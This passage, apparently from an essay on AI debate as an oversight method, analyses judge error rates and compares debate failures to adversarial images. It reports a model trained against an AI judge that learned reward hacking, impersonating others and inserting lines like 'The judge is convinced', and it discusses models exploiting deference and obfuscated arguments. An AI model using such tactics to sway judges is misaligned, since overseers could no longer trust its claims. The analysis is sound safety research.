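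The same reasoning applies at every level of a longer argument. If the chance of picking a false claim is at least one in four at each of five levels, a dishonest debater loses at least one run in 1,024 on average. About 3,000 runs would expose the lie 95 per cent of the time, whereas the complete argument would have more than nine billion end points. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers.

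Their guarantee assumes that the judge's final answers are correct, and even a small error rate can undermine it. Suppose judges wrongly reject 1 per cent of true final claims. An honest debater then loses about ten runs in every thousand because of judges' mistakes, while a dishonest one is guaranteed to lose only at least one in a thousand for lying. Losses therefore no longer reliably show which debater is honest. Adding judges solves the problem only if their mistakes are independent. In that case, even if each judge is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the majority of 11 judges is wrong about three times in 10,000.

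### Which failures resemble adversarial examples

The closest parallel to the bear image altered to be seen as a truck comes from an AI judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), researchers trained a model to win another model's approval. Without an opponent, the trained model learned to impersonate others and insert remarks such as "The judge is convinced". These tactics have as little to do with the right answer as the faint pattern in the image has to do with trucks, and they worked because an optimiser had found something the judge responded to. Adding an opponent made the judge harder to exploit. With a weakened judge, letting the trained model reply to its opponent raised accuracy almost to the level the normal judge reached without the reply.

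Nobody has found such a remark that works on people. Deferring to a usually reliable adviser is a more ordinary weakness, but the adviser's track record fits Ilyas and colleagues' definition of a useful but non-robust feature well. A model's track record is a useful cue, since copying GPT-4 would have scored slightly better than the average freelancer. It isn't robust, because a model can be right on every question that people can check and wrong on the one that matters for its objective. A model can exploit this deference without searching through thousands of texts. An opponent who can explain the particular mistake is a plausible defence.

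Obfuscated arguments cause a different kind of failure from adversarial images. An adversarial image makes the observer give a wrong answer, and a better observer would get it right. With an obfuscated argument, the judge answers every question correctly and still can't tell which debater is honest, so training or replacing the judge wouldn't help. The defender also has to search for the one bad step in the argument, whereas with an adversarial image the attacker has to search for one effective direction among some 150,000.

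The inference from images to arguments therefore matters mainly for the small question at the end of a debate. To win, Bob would need a narrow dispute, such as which version of a library is installed, that people reliably judge wrongly even after Alice has explained Bob's mistake. The human experiments so far can't show how common such disputes are, because nobody has trained a debater to look for them.
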